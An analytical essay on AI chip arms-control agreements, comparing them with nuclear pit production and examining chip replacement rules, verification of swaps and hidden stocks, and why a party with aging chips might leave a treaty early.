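Warheads also need a pit, a hollow plutonium sphere that conventional explosives crush to start the nuclear reaction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) reports that the United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 pits a year during the Cold War at its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. The government closed the plant abruptly in 1989 because it broke environmental and other regulations. Scheber (2025) notes that the country completed only about a third of the planned W88 warheads, which were then being built for submarine missiles. Russia kept making pits. For years afterwards, the two countries accepted similar limits on their arsenals, although only Russia could make pits in quantity.

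The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not require either to destroy the rest. Soon after the signing, Bukharin's *A Breakdown of Breakout* compared how many new warheads each side could build in a year if it broke out of the treaty. That number depends on the supply of pits and the capacity to assemble warheads.

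| Estimates from 2002 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Working life of a pit | 40–60 years | 10–15 years |
| New pits per year | 50 planned | Up to 2,000 |
| Pits in reserve | About 5,000 | Few |
| Warheads it could assemble per year | 4,000 | Up to 7,000 |
| New warheads in the first year | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Russia made so many pits because they did not last long. Bukharin suggests that faulty welds may have let air reach the plutonium and corrode it. In the 1980s, a stock of perhaps 40,000 warheads with a ten-year life would have needed 4,000 new pits a year to stay the same size. American pits lasted several times as long, so the United States could rely on its reserve. Russia was also short of missiles and bombers, and Bukharin estimates that it could deploy no more than 500 of its 2,000 new warheads.

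Each side still feared the other's advantage. The US Defense Department cited Russia's "warm production base" as a reason to keep thousands of warheads in storage, and Russian officials saw the stored warheads as preparation for a breakout. Bukharin thought the United States had little to fear unless it made much deeper cuts. If both sides cut to 500 deployed warheads and the United States gave up its reserves, Russia could have 2,500 after a year, while the United States could add only a few hundred. He proposed that the United States eliminate its stored warheads but keep 2,000 spare pits, which would protect it while alarming Russia less.

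Bukharin's comparison covers only the first year. At these rates, the output of Russia's factories would match the 5,000 American reserve pits after two and a half years, and Russia would have the advantage after that. Bukharin doubted that Russia could sustain such an effort, because it lacked money and might run short of tritium or other parts.

American production has recovered slowly. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds the country's warheads, aims to make at least 80 pits a year, according to its *Pit Production* (2023). Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* reports that officials told Congress they would miss the 2030 deadline. A 2023 trade article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group puts the date in the mid-2030s. The agency produced the first new pit for its W87-1 warhead in October 2024. At 80 pits a year, replacing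 the pits in all of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the US stockpile would take about 46 years.

Analysts disagree about whether this is a problem. The Heritage Foundation (2021) warns that the present pits could all fail at about the same time because Rocky Flats made them within a fairly short period. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *It's Time to Rethink US Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing* argues that the pits are in no danger of failing and that the country can maintain its existing warheads for decades without new pits. NNSA acknowledges the common view that pits last a long time but says that the damage from radioactive decay is hard to quantify. A stock of chips bought within two or three years would carry the same risk of failing together, and there is even less evidence on when that might happen.

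In this case the United States was in B's position, and it stayed secure because its pits were durable and it had thousands to spare. B could likewise protect itself against wear by running its chips gently and storing spares, though A might see the spares as a threat, as Russia did. Neither measure would protect B against obsolescence. An American pit from 1985 is about as destructive as a new Russian one, and a few hundred working warheads may be enough to deter an attack however many the other side has. Russia's constant remanufacturing mainly kept its arsenal from shrinking, but a party that replaced its chips as often would also get faster chips, by a factor of about 4.5 every five years in the earlier example.

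## Rules for replacing and retiring chips, and how to check them

A replacement right sets what a party may add when a chip fails or leaves service. Negotiators could allow no replacements, one new chip for each old one, or new chips with the same total performance as the old ones. They could also allow replacement only once a chip has failed or reached a set age. B cannot make or buy chips, so it can't use these rights, but they still affect B because they determine how quickly A's stock improves.

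### Four replacement rights

The table applies these rights to the earlier example, in which A and B each start with a million H100s, 2 percent of chips fail each year and new chips get 35 percent faster each year. After five years, B has 0.90 million H100-equivalents and needs 320 days to break out, whichever right A has. A's times assume no new production during the breakout.

| What A may do | A's stock after five years (million H100-equivalents) | A's breakout time | Working chips A retires |
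|---|---|---|---|
| Replace nothing | 0.90 | 320 days | None |
| Replace a fifth each year, one for one | 2.69 | 108 days | About 180,000 a year |
| Replace a fifth each year, at equal performance | 1.00 | 289 days | About 180,000 a year |
| Replace failed chips only, one for one | 1.17 | 248 days | None |
| Replace failed and five-year-old chips, one for one | 4.31 | 67 days | About 900,000 in year five |

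If the agreement bans replacements, the two stocks shrink together and inspectors only have to confirm that no new chips arrive. But A could restart its factories after breaking out. If, after a five-month delay, they delivered 5 million H100-equivalents a year, A would need 249 days instead of 320. The ban also gives both parties a reason to buy chips and hide them before signing. Barnett warns that governments expecting a prohibition on advanced AI might stockpile chips.

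One-for-one replacement rewards A for retiring chips that still work. By the fifth year, A gets a chip 4.5 times as fast for each H100 it gives up. Equal-performance replacement removes that gain, because A has to give up 4.5 H100s for each new chip. A might still upgrade to save electricity or to get better memory, which rated speed doesn't measure. It would also be tempted to keep some of the chips it was supposed to give up.

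If A may replace only failed chips, its stock improves no faster than its chips wear out, but A gains by declaring working chips broken. Inspectors should test each chip before approving a replacement, because most of the errors at Delta went away without anyone replacing the chip. Testing would not catch an owner who ruined a chip on purpose, for instance by overheating it. Inspectors could look for suspiciously high failure rates, but estimates of the normal rate range from under 1 percent to 9 percent a year. If A got 9 percent of its chips replaced each year instead of 2 percent, its stock would reach 1.69 million H100-equivalents in five years, and it could break out in 171 days.

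An age limit is easier to check, but it can allow many upgrades at once. In the table's last case, A's stock jumps from 1.17 to 4.31 million H100-equivalents on the fifth anniversary, when A may replace all its surviving original chips. The treaty could spread these replacements over several years, but A would still end up with much faster chips.

The safest combination is to allow replacement only after a confirmed failure, and only with a chip of equal performance, much as the Iran deal did for centrifuges. If A falsely reported a failure, it would get a chip no faster than the one it gave up. Inspectors would also handle only about 20,000 dead chips a year, or 80 each working day, instead of 200,000 chips that mostly still work.

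If A does retire working chips, some could go to B. B loses about 20,000 H100s a year, and a ninth of the working chips A retires would be enough to replace them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already presumes approval for chip sales between parties. But B would then depend on A for its supply, and A could stop selling at any time.

### Checking a swap

For each swap, inspectors have to confirm where the new chip came from and that nobody can use the old one again. They can start with the draft treaty's register of serial numbers. A party must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move.

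*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could test such a register by picking serial numbers at random and requiring the operator to produce those chips. If 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of a million, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of detecting the theft of 16 chips, inspectors would have to check about 170,000. Baker also suggests that sites hold each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that an operator can't keep claiming to have just shipped the ones inspectors ask for.

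In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose requiring new chips to be entered in the register at the factory and regularly auditing the sites that receive them. They acknowledge that AI chips are harder to track than many controlled goods, because factories make millions a year and the chips are easy to carry. But Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Their survey rates how feasible various checks are and how long each would take to prepare.

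| Check | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspecting chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring what enters and leaves data centres | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by timing their replies to distant servers | High | 2–4 years |
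| Tracking raw materials and component parts | Medium | 1–3 years |

These are rough estimates that assume governments strongly support an agreement. Most of the other methods in the survey need years of research, but a basic check on chip swaps could use simpler ones, such as serial numbers, cameras and inspectors.

Measuring electricity use would be a weaker check. Inspectors could compare a site's consumption with what its declared chips should draw, but Scher and Thiergart note that this is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips. Any rule that allows upgrades creates such a mix. A site's 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts. If inspectors' estimate of that figure could be off by 2 percent, the site could hide the electricity use of 2,000 undeclared H100s, or of about 780 Rubins, which together have the total processing performance of 6,800 H100s.

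The draft treaty requires supervised destruction of the replaced chip by an approved method, followed by a certificate. Baker points out that an owner could falsely claim to have melted chips, and suggests having inspectors present and leaving cameras running between their visits. Without such checks, A could divert 10,000 of the 180,000 working chips it retires each year, enough for a cluster that could exceed the draft's training ceiling in little more than a day.

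Inspectors could instead disable retired chips by removing them from their servers. This is easy to verify, because AI chips can't run without racks, cooling and network equipment. It is also easy to reverse after a breakout, so it suits chips that a party may use again, such as an agreed reserve of spares.

### Spare parts

A party that can stockpile processors and memory as "spares" can assemble them into extra chips later. The register should therefore include processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and owners should have to hand in a failed part to get a new one. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would already monitor the production of processor dies and HBM.

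A factory could also hide good processors among its rejects. Suppose 700,000 of a million dies work, but the factory reports only 600,000. It could ship the other 100,000 out as scrap unless inspectors also track the rejects. Baker suggests detecting under-reporting by putting instruments on chip-making machines, checking purchases of materials and monitoring what leaves the factory. Inspectors could also track high-bandwidth memory, because most AI chips need it and a few companies make nearly all of it.

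The draft also bans owners from salvaging or reselling parts of broken chips without permission. This would hurt B more than A, because broken hardware may be B's only source of spares. Inspectors could reduce the harm by destroying the processor and its memory but letting B keep power supplies, cooling parts and circuit boards.

### Storing chips until they are obsolete

As an alternative to supervising destruction, Baker suggests requiring that chips be stored long enough to become "unusable or obsolete" before they are destroyed. A false destruction report would then matter less, since the missing chips would be worth little.

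Most chips would probably still work after a few years in storage. Even if 9 percent failed each year, the high estimate for chips in use, more than 60 percent would still work after five years. Stored chips also avoid the heat and heavy use that wear out running chips.

Chips in storage become obsolete only relative to newer ones. If new chips get 35 percent faster each year, an H100 that has spent five years in storage is 22 percent as fast as a new chip, but its own speed is unchanged. Better methods also shorten any breakout. At the start of the agreement, 100,000 H100s would need 7.9 years to do the 10^28 FLOP in the breakout example. After five years in storage, the same chips could achieve the same result in 3.2 years if methods had improved 1.2-fold a year, or in 12 days if methods had improved threefold a year.

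Storing retired chips would also give A a large reserve. If A replaced a fifth of its stock each year at equal performance and had to store the old chips for five years, it would have about 900,000 working H100s in storage by the end of the fifth year. With enough servers and electricity to use them, it could break out in about 150 days instead of 289. Destroying chips soon after they leave service is safer, though a short wait could help inspectors by letting them check and destroy chips in batches.

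Baker's idea makes more sense if everyone's computing power keeps growing and the main worry is a rival with the latest chips. Under a cap that stops this growth, old chips remain a larger share of everyone's computing power.

### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can only check swaps of chips they know about. Nuclear inspections have had the same limitation. Baker found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive international safeguards. But the system was designed mainly to check declared sites, and inspectors repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. They later investigated undeclared sites in Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria, relying mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies in every case but Iraq.

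Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion for AI chips. They think tracking new chips from the factory would be enough today, because nobody could build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Finding existing chips is harder. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the data they use, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

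Smaller hidden sites are harder to recognise. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government actively concealing its sites could hide ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

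Tracking all new production would at least stop hidden stocks from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only when a country joins the agreement. For this to work, retired chips and spare parts must also not leak out of declared sites, since a hidden cluster could use them to replace failed hardware. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the repair trade and having governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for secret use.

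If these controls work, hidden chips that fail won't be replaced, and the rest will fall further behind new ones. Some people therefore question the need to search for old chips, since new production will soon dwarf them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the world's total.

Suppose 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, are hidden when the agreement begins. If 9 percent fail each year and the world's stock triples annually, the hidden share falls to about 0.004 percent in five years, but about 190,000 H100-equivalents would still work. Without better methods, they would need 4.2 years for the 10^28 FLOP task, compared with 2.6 years for the full hidden stock at the start. They would need 1.7 years if methods had improved 1.2-fold a year, or six days if methods had improved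 threefold a year, ignoring the minimum length of a single training run.

Relative size matters more if the monitored parties keep developing AI, or can restart quickly enough to overtake a secret project. The reply by Scher and colleagues is more convincing for an agreement under which everyone else has stopped. Aging makes a hidden stock less dangerous only if its chips fail faster than methods improve.

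Even a few surviving chips could matter if a dangerous model already exists. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that checking which models run on chips would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all relevant clusters. Under Epoch AI's assumption of a five-year average life, about 130 of 300,000 hidden H100s would still work after ten years. Thirteen H100s can hold one of today's top open models in memory.

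## Why the side with aging chips may leave an agreement early

Inspections can show B that A is following the rules, but B's position will still weaken if those rules let A replace its chips. B can estimate years in advance how far behind it will be, which gives it a reason to consider breaking the agreement early, while its own chips are still useful.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists have studied the same choice in wars between rising and declining powers. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why governments may still fail to reach one, even if they agree about who is stronger.

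Suppose A is about to grow stronger. It would promise now not to use its new strength to demand more, because the promise would keep B from attacking. But nothing would hold A to the promise once it is stronger, so B has no reason to believe it. This is called a commitment problem, and it can lead B to fight while its chances are still good.

B may act even if it never expects A to attack, because it fears the worse terms it will have to accept in peacetime. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised to hold back in the Balkans, but Austria-Hungary would have had no way to enforce the promise later. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, though he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

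Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a simple condition. Let Δ be the coming rise in A's chance of winning a conflict, and d the share of the disputed benefits that a conflict would destroy. If both governments care enough about the future, B does better to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what B loses by waiting, and the right side is what the conflict costs.

For a chip agreement, the conflict is whatever follows a collapse, which could be a race to build the forbidden AI, a round of sanctions, attacks on data centres or a war. The term d covers all the damage from that conflict, including the risk that AI built in a hurry harms both sides.

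### A numerical example

Suppose the matters in dispute are worth 100 a year in total. If the agreement collapses now, A and B each have a 50 percent chance of getting their way, and the collapse destroys 10 percent of the value. By leaving now, B can expect 0.5 × 90 = 45 a year.

If B stays, its chance will fall to 30 percent. A could then expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 from a collapse and wouldn't settle for less. That would leave B with at most 37, so B does better to leave. Powell's condition gives the same answer, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is more than 0.1.

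Both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 50 every year, since each gets only 45 if B leaves now. But after the shift A could get 63 by breaking that deal, so B has no reason to rely on it. Giving B a larger share at the start may not be enough either. Suppose B values each year 10 percent less than the one before. Getting all 100 in the first year and 37 in each later year would then be worth as much to B as a steady 43.3 a year, which is still less than the 45 it gets by leaving.

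The slower B's chance falls, the longer B keeps better terms. The table shows what B can get by staying, stated as a steady yearly amount, if its chance falls evenly from 50 to 30 percent and A's demands rise accordingly.

| Time over which B's chance falls | Collapse destroys 5% (leaving gives 47.5) | Collapse destroys 10% (leaving gives 45) | Collapse destroys 20% (leaving gives 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
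| 1 year | 35.4 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| 5 years | 38.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| 10 years | 41.4 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| 20 years | 45.0 | 47.9 | 53.7 |

B stays if a collapse would destroy 20 percent of the value, even if the whole shift takes only a year. At 10 percent, B stays only if the shift takes about 12 years or more, and at 5 percent it leaves even if the shift takes 20 years. Under Powell's condition, when a collapse would destroy more than a third of the value, B would stay even if B's chance were about to fall from 50 percent to zero.

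### What monitoring can fix

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine a related problem, in which one state might arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

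Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. A 33 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if λ is 10 percent, but the chance has to be 88 percent if λ is 20 percent. Newer chips raise λ because a violator needs less time to finish. Inspections that deter A when the parties sign may therefore be too weak after A upgrades its chips.

Coe and Vaynman find that perfect monitoring would always make a deal possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value. In practice, inspections often reveal other things of military value. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships partly because spies could count them without inspections.

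Large data centres are also easy to see from outside, but checking what their chips are doing requires access to buildings that may hold commercial and military secrets. An article in War on the Rocks applies this trade-off to AI and adds that some nuclear agreements depended on the two sides being roughly equal, a condition that may be missing in a race that could give one side a lasting monopoly.

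Inspections become riskier for B as it weakens. Scher and colleagues want each party to gather its chips into declared sites, partly because others could then disable the chips more easily. The register of sites might look like a list of targets to a government with few chips left and no way to replace them.

Even perfect monitoring would not solve B's main problem. Under a cap on the number of chips, A shifts the balance of power by making upgrades that the agreement permits, so inspectors would find no violation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, the balance shifts because one side cheats.

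### When leaving would be tempting

B has the most reason to leave when it can foresee a sudden change. In the earlier five-year example, if the agreement caps the number of chips and methods improve 1.2-fold a year, A's breakout time falls from 70 days after four years to 43 days after five. If B needs 60 days to detect a breakout and respond, it loses its protection during the fifth year.

Powell's analysis suggests that such jumps are more dangerous than gradual change, because when power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust their terms in small steps. If a collapse would destroy 10 percent of the value, adjusting the terms cannot make up for a jump of more than 11 percentage points in A's chance of winning. A rule that let A replace all its chips when they turned five years old could cause a jump on a date that everyone knew in advance.

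But a breakout would be a poor way for B to leave the agreement. After four years B would need 151 days, more than twice as long as A, so A could start after B and still finish first. B's best chance of finishing first is to start on the first day, when both need 289 days, but the other parties would then have the most time to stop it.

B could instead withdraw openly and look for a supplier outside the agreement, or attack A's factories and data centres. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine why a state might go to war to deny a rival the advantages of advanced AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

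B would do better to stay in several situations. One is when B's chips are wearing out but A cannot upgrade. In the earlier example, losing 2 percent of its chips a year for five years adds only about a month to B's breakout time. That is probably too small a change to justify the harm a collapse would do.

Quick detection also makes leaving less attractive, because the others can stop B before it gains anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements relying only on verification become unstable if a brief violation could be decisive. But if checks run almost in real time, the violation would have to succeed within hours. Gan adds that monitoring must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one of his examples, where computing power keeps growing during a pause, cooperation stops being sustainable after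 month 18.9.

The breakout gap may also have little effect on who prevails. If B's nuclear weapons would still deter A after A built more capable AI, A's chance of getting its way might rise only slightly, however large its lead in chips. Nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence would hold against superintelligence, so two governments could draw different conclusions from the same gap.

Finally, both governments may fear the technology itself. If they believe a race has a 30 percent chance of ruining them both, d is at least 0.3, and B would leave only if its chance of winning were about to fall by more than 43 percentage points. Scher and colleagues rely on this motive because they think everybody would lose a race to superintelligence. But both governments have to share the fear, because if only B is afraid, it will stay in the agreement, but A can threaten a race to get better terms.

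### Either side could be the one in decline

A side that has chip factories can also weaken during an agreement. China makes its own chips, but they are years behind American designs, so for now it would fall further behind under a cap that let both sides upgrade. Its position could improve later, since its output may grow more than tenfold by 2030 if its factories are free to expand. In that case, the United States might want to leave before the new factories opened.

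The United States also depends on Taiwan and South Korea for chips. If a war or blockade cut off that supply, American factories might not be able to replace even the chips that failed. A cutoff would weaken a country's prospects much more suddenly than wear does, which makes it more dangerous by Powell's condition. An importer that expects a cutoff soon is in the strongest position to act before it happens, while it still has recent chips and a working supply.

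### Guaranteed supplies and shared factories

A could promise to replace every chip of B's that fails. But B would have to trust A to keep delivering after A had become stronger, so the original problem would remain. Recent experience gives importers little reason to trust such promises. Rhodium Group recounts that American officials described their 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip as a bargaining tool, and that China used its licences for rare earth materials in the same dispute. It thinks Beijing is unwilling to let its security depend on its main rival.

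The rare earths dispute also suggests how a guarantee might hold. If B supplies something that A needs just as urgently, each can punish the other for stopping deliveries. Most countries without chip factories have nothing comparable to offer.

A could instead deliver ten years of spares in advance, about 200,000 for a stock of a million chips. B would no longer depend on A's later goodwill, but A would have to trust B not to switch on the spares all at once. If B did so on the first day, its breakout time would fall from 289 days to 241. Storing the spares in a neutral country would reduce this risk, but both parties would have to trust the host. B's chips would still become obsolete, so the agreement would also have to limit A's upgrades.

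Another possibility is a factory that both sides own, or that an international body runs, with a fixed share of the output for each party. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for one. B would have to trust the operators not to withhold its share, and A would have to trust B's engineers not to use what they learned to build a factory at home. Both would also have to trust the host country's government not to seize the site.

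Taiwan, which makes most of the leading processors, would be a difficult host because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Letting inspectors in is a much smaller step than giving foreign governments joint control of the factories.

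### Stricter rules for equipment than for chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips. Before approving an equipment sale, the United States and China would assess the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry most about a state that joins, uses its membership to build a chip industry and then leaves.

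Chipmaking equipment matters more than a stock of chips. Suppose a state buys a million H100s and loses 2 percent a year. After five years it has about 900,000. If it instead buys the machines to make a million a year, it has about 4.8 million after five years of production, and the factory is still running when the state withdraws from the agreement. The state could also use the factory to replace chips that others destroyed.

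Scher and colleagues base the distinction partly on the assumption that chips last only a few years. Delta's replacement records suggest that most chips would work for longer, and old chips remain valuable if nobody can get much better ones. A large chip sale could therefore affect the balance for longer than the draft assumes. The distinction still holds, because a factory adds chips every year, while the number of working chips from a single shipment only falls.

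The equipment rule stops a state without factories from preparing a breakout, but it also keeps that state dependent on others for replacement chips. If A keeps its own factories without limit, the rule makes B's decline more certain and gives B more reason to leave. Scher and colleagues count the freedom to make and own chips without provoking a protective response as an incentive to join. B would lack much of that incentive.

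To treat the parties more equally, the agreement would have to limit existing factories too. The draft's optional cap on annual chip production could do this, but either leading power could block it by withholding consent. Even with a cap, B would have to trust that A's spare capacity stayed idle, and A would have to trust that B was not building a secret supply chain. Dismantling the spare machines would reassure B more than a promise not to use them, because A would need years to replace them.

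### Falling caps, renegotiation and compensation

If B's stock will shrink anyway, the cap could shrink with it. At a loss of 2 percent a year, a cap that starts at a million H100-equivalents would fall to about 900,000 after five years, and A would have to give up chips to stay under it. B would rely on inspectors to confirm that A had destroyed them.

The rate is hard to choose because estimates of how fast chips fail differ widely. If B lost 9 percent a year, it would have fewer than 650,000 chips left when the cap was 900,000. The cap could follow B's actual losses instead, but then B could hide working chips and report them as failed to force A's limit down, so A would need inspectors to certify every loss. A falling cap would also leave A's factories in place unless the agreement limited them separately.

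Scheduled renegotiation would let the parties correct a bad estimate. The draft treaty calls for a review conference every three years, but amendments need the agreement of both leading powers. If A were one of them, it could refuse any change that helped B, and it would have more reason to refuse as its lead grew. B would have to trust A to bargain as fairly as before, even as A grew stronger.

An automatic rule would protect B better. For instance, A's permitted production could fall whenever its stock exceeded B's by a set amount. A could still break the rule, but inspectors could report that as a violation, whereas refusing to amend a treaty is legal. Frequent small adjustments should also be safer than rare large ones, because they avoid the sudden shifts that Powell warns about.

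A fixed end date is riskier than a review. Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. A would have more resources to prepare with, so B might want to leave before those preparations began.

A could also compensate B for B's decline. Fearon describes an old practice in European diplomacy in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack. A could similarly give B some of its working chips. A could break a promise more easily than it could take back chips B already has, but A would have to trust B not to use them for a breakout.

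Money raises the same question of who pays first. In the numerical example with a sudden shift, B needs another 8 a year to make staying as good as leaving, equivalent to a single payment of about 80. B could take the money and leave if A pays it all at the start, but if A pays in instalments, it could stop once it was stronger. A third country could hold the money and release part of it each year that B complied, provided both sides trusted that country.

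A might also try to prove that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could do this if AI gave it a decisive lead over its rivals. It finds this hard if those rivals are very confident that the United States will gain such a lead and use it against them, but more promising if they are unsure. A predictable decline in B's chips would remove some of that uncertainty.

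The draft treaty relies more on deterring withdrawal. A party must give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others may attack the project. These rules would deter B if the others were willing to enforce them, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though sanctions followed. A would be harder to punish than B, and if only B, the weaker party, feared the penalties, it would be less willing to sign.

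Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's declared chip clusters. This could bind both sides more equally. If the switches worked, A would risk losing its newer chips if it used them in a breakout, so upgrades would threaten B less. But each side would have to trust the other not to use its switch without cause, and B would also have to trust that A had no large stock of chips that the switch couldn't shut down.
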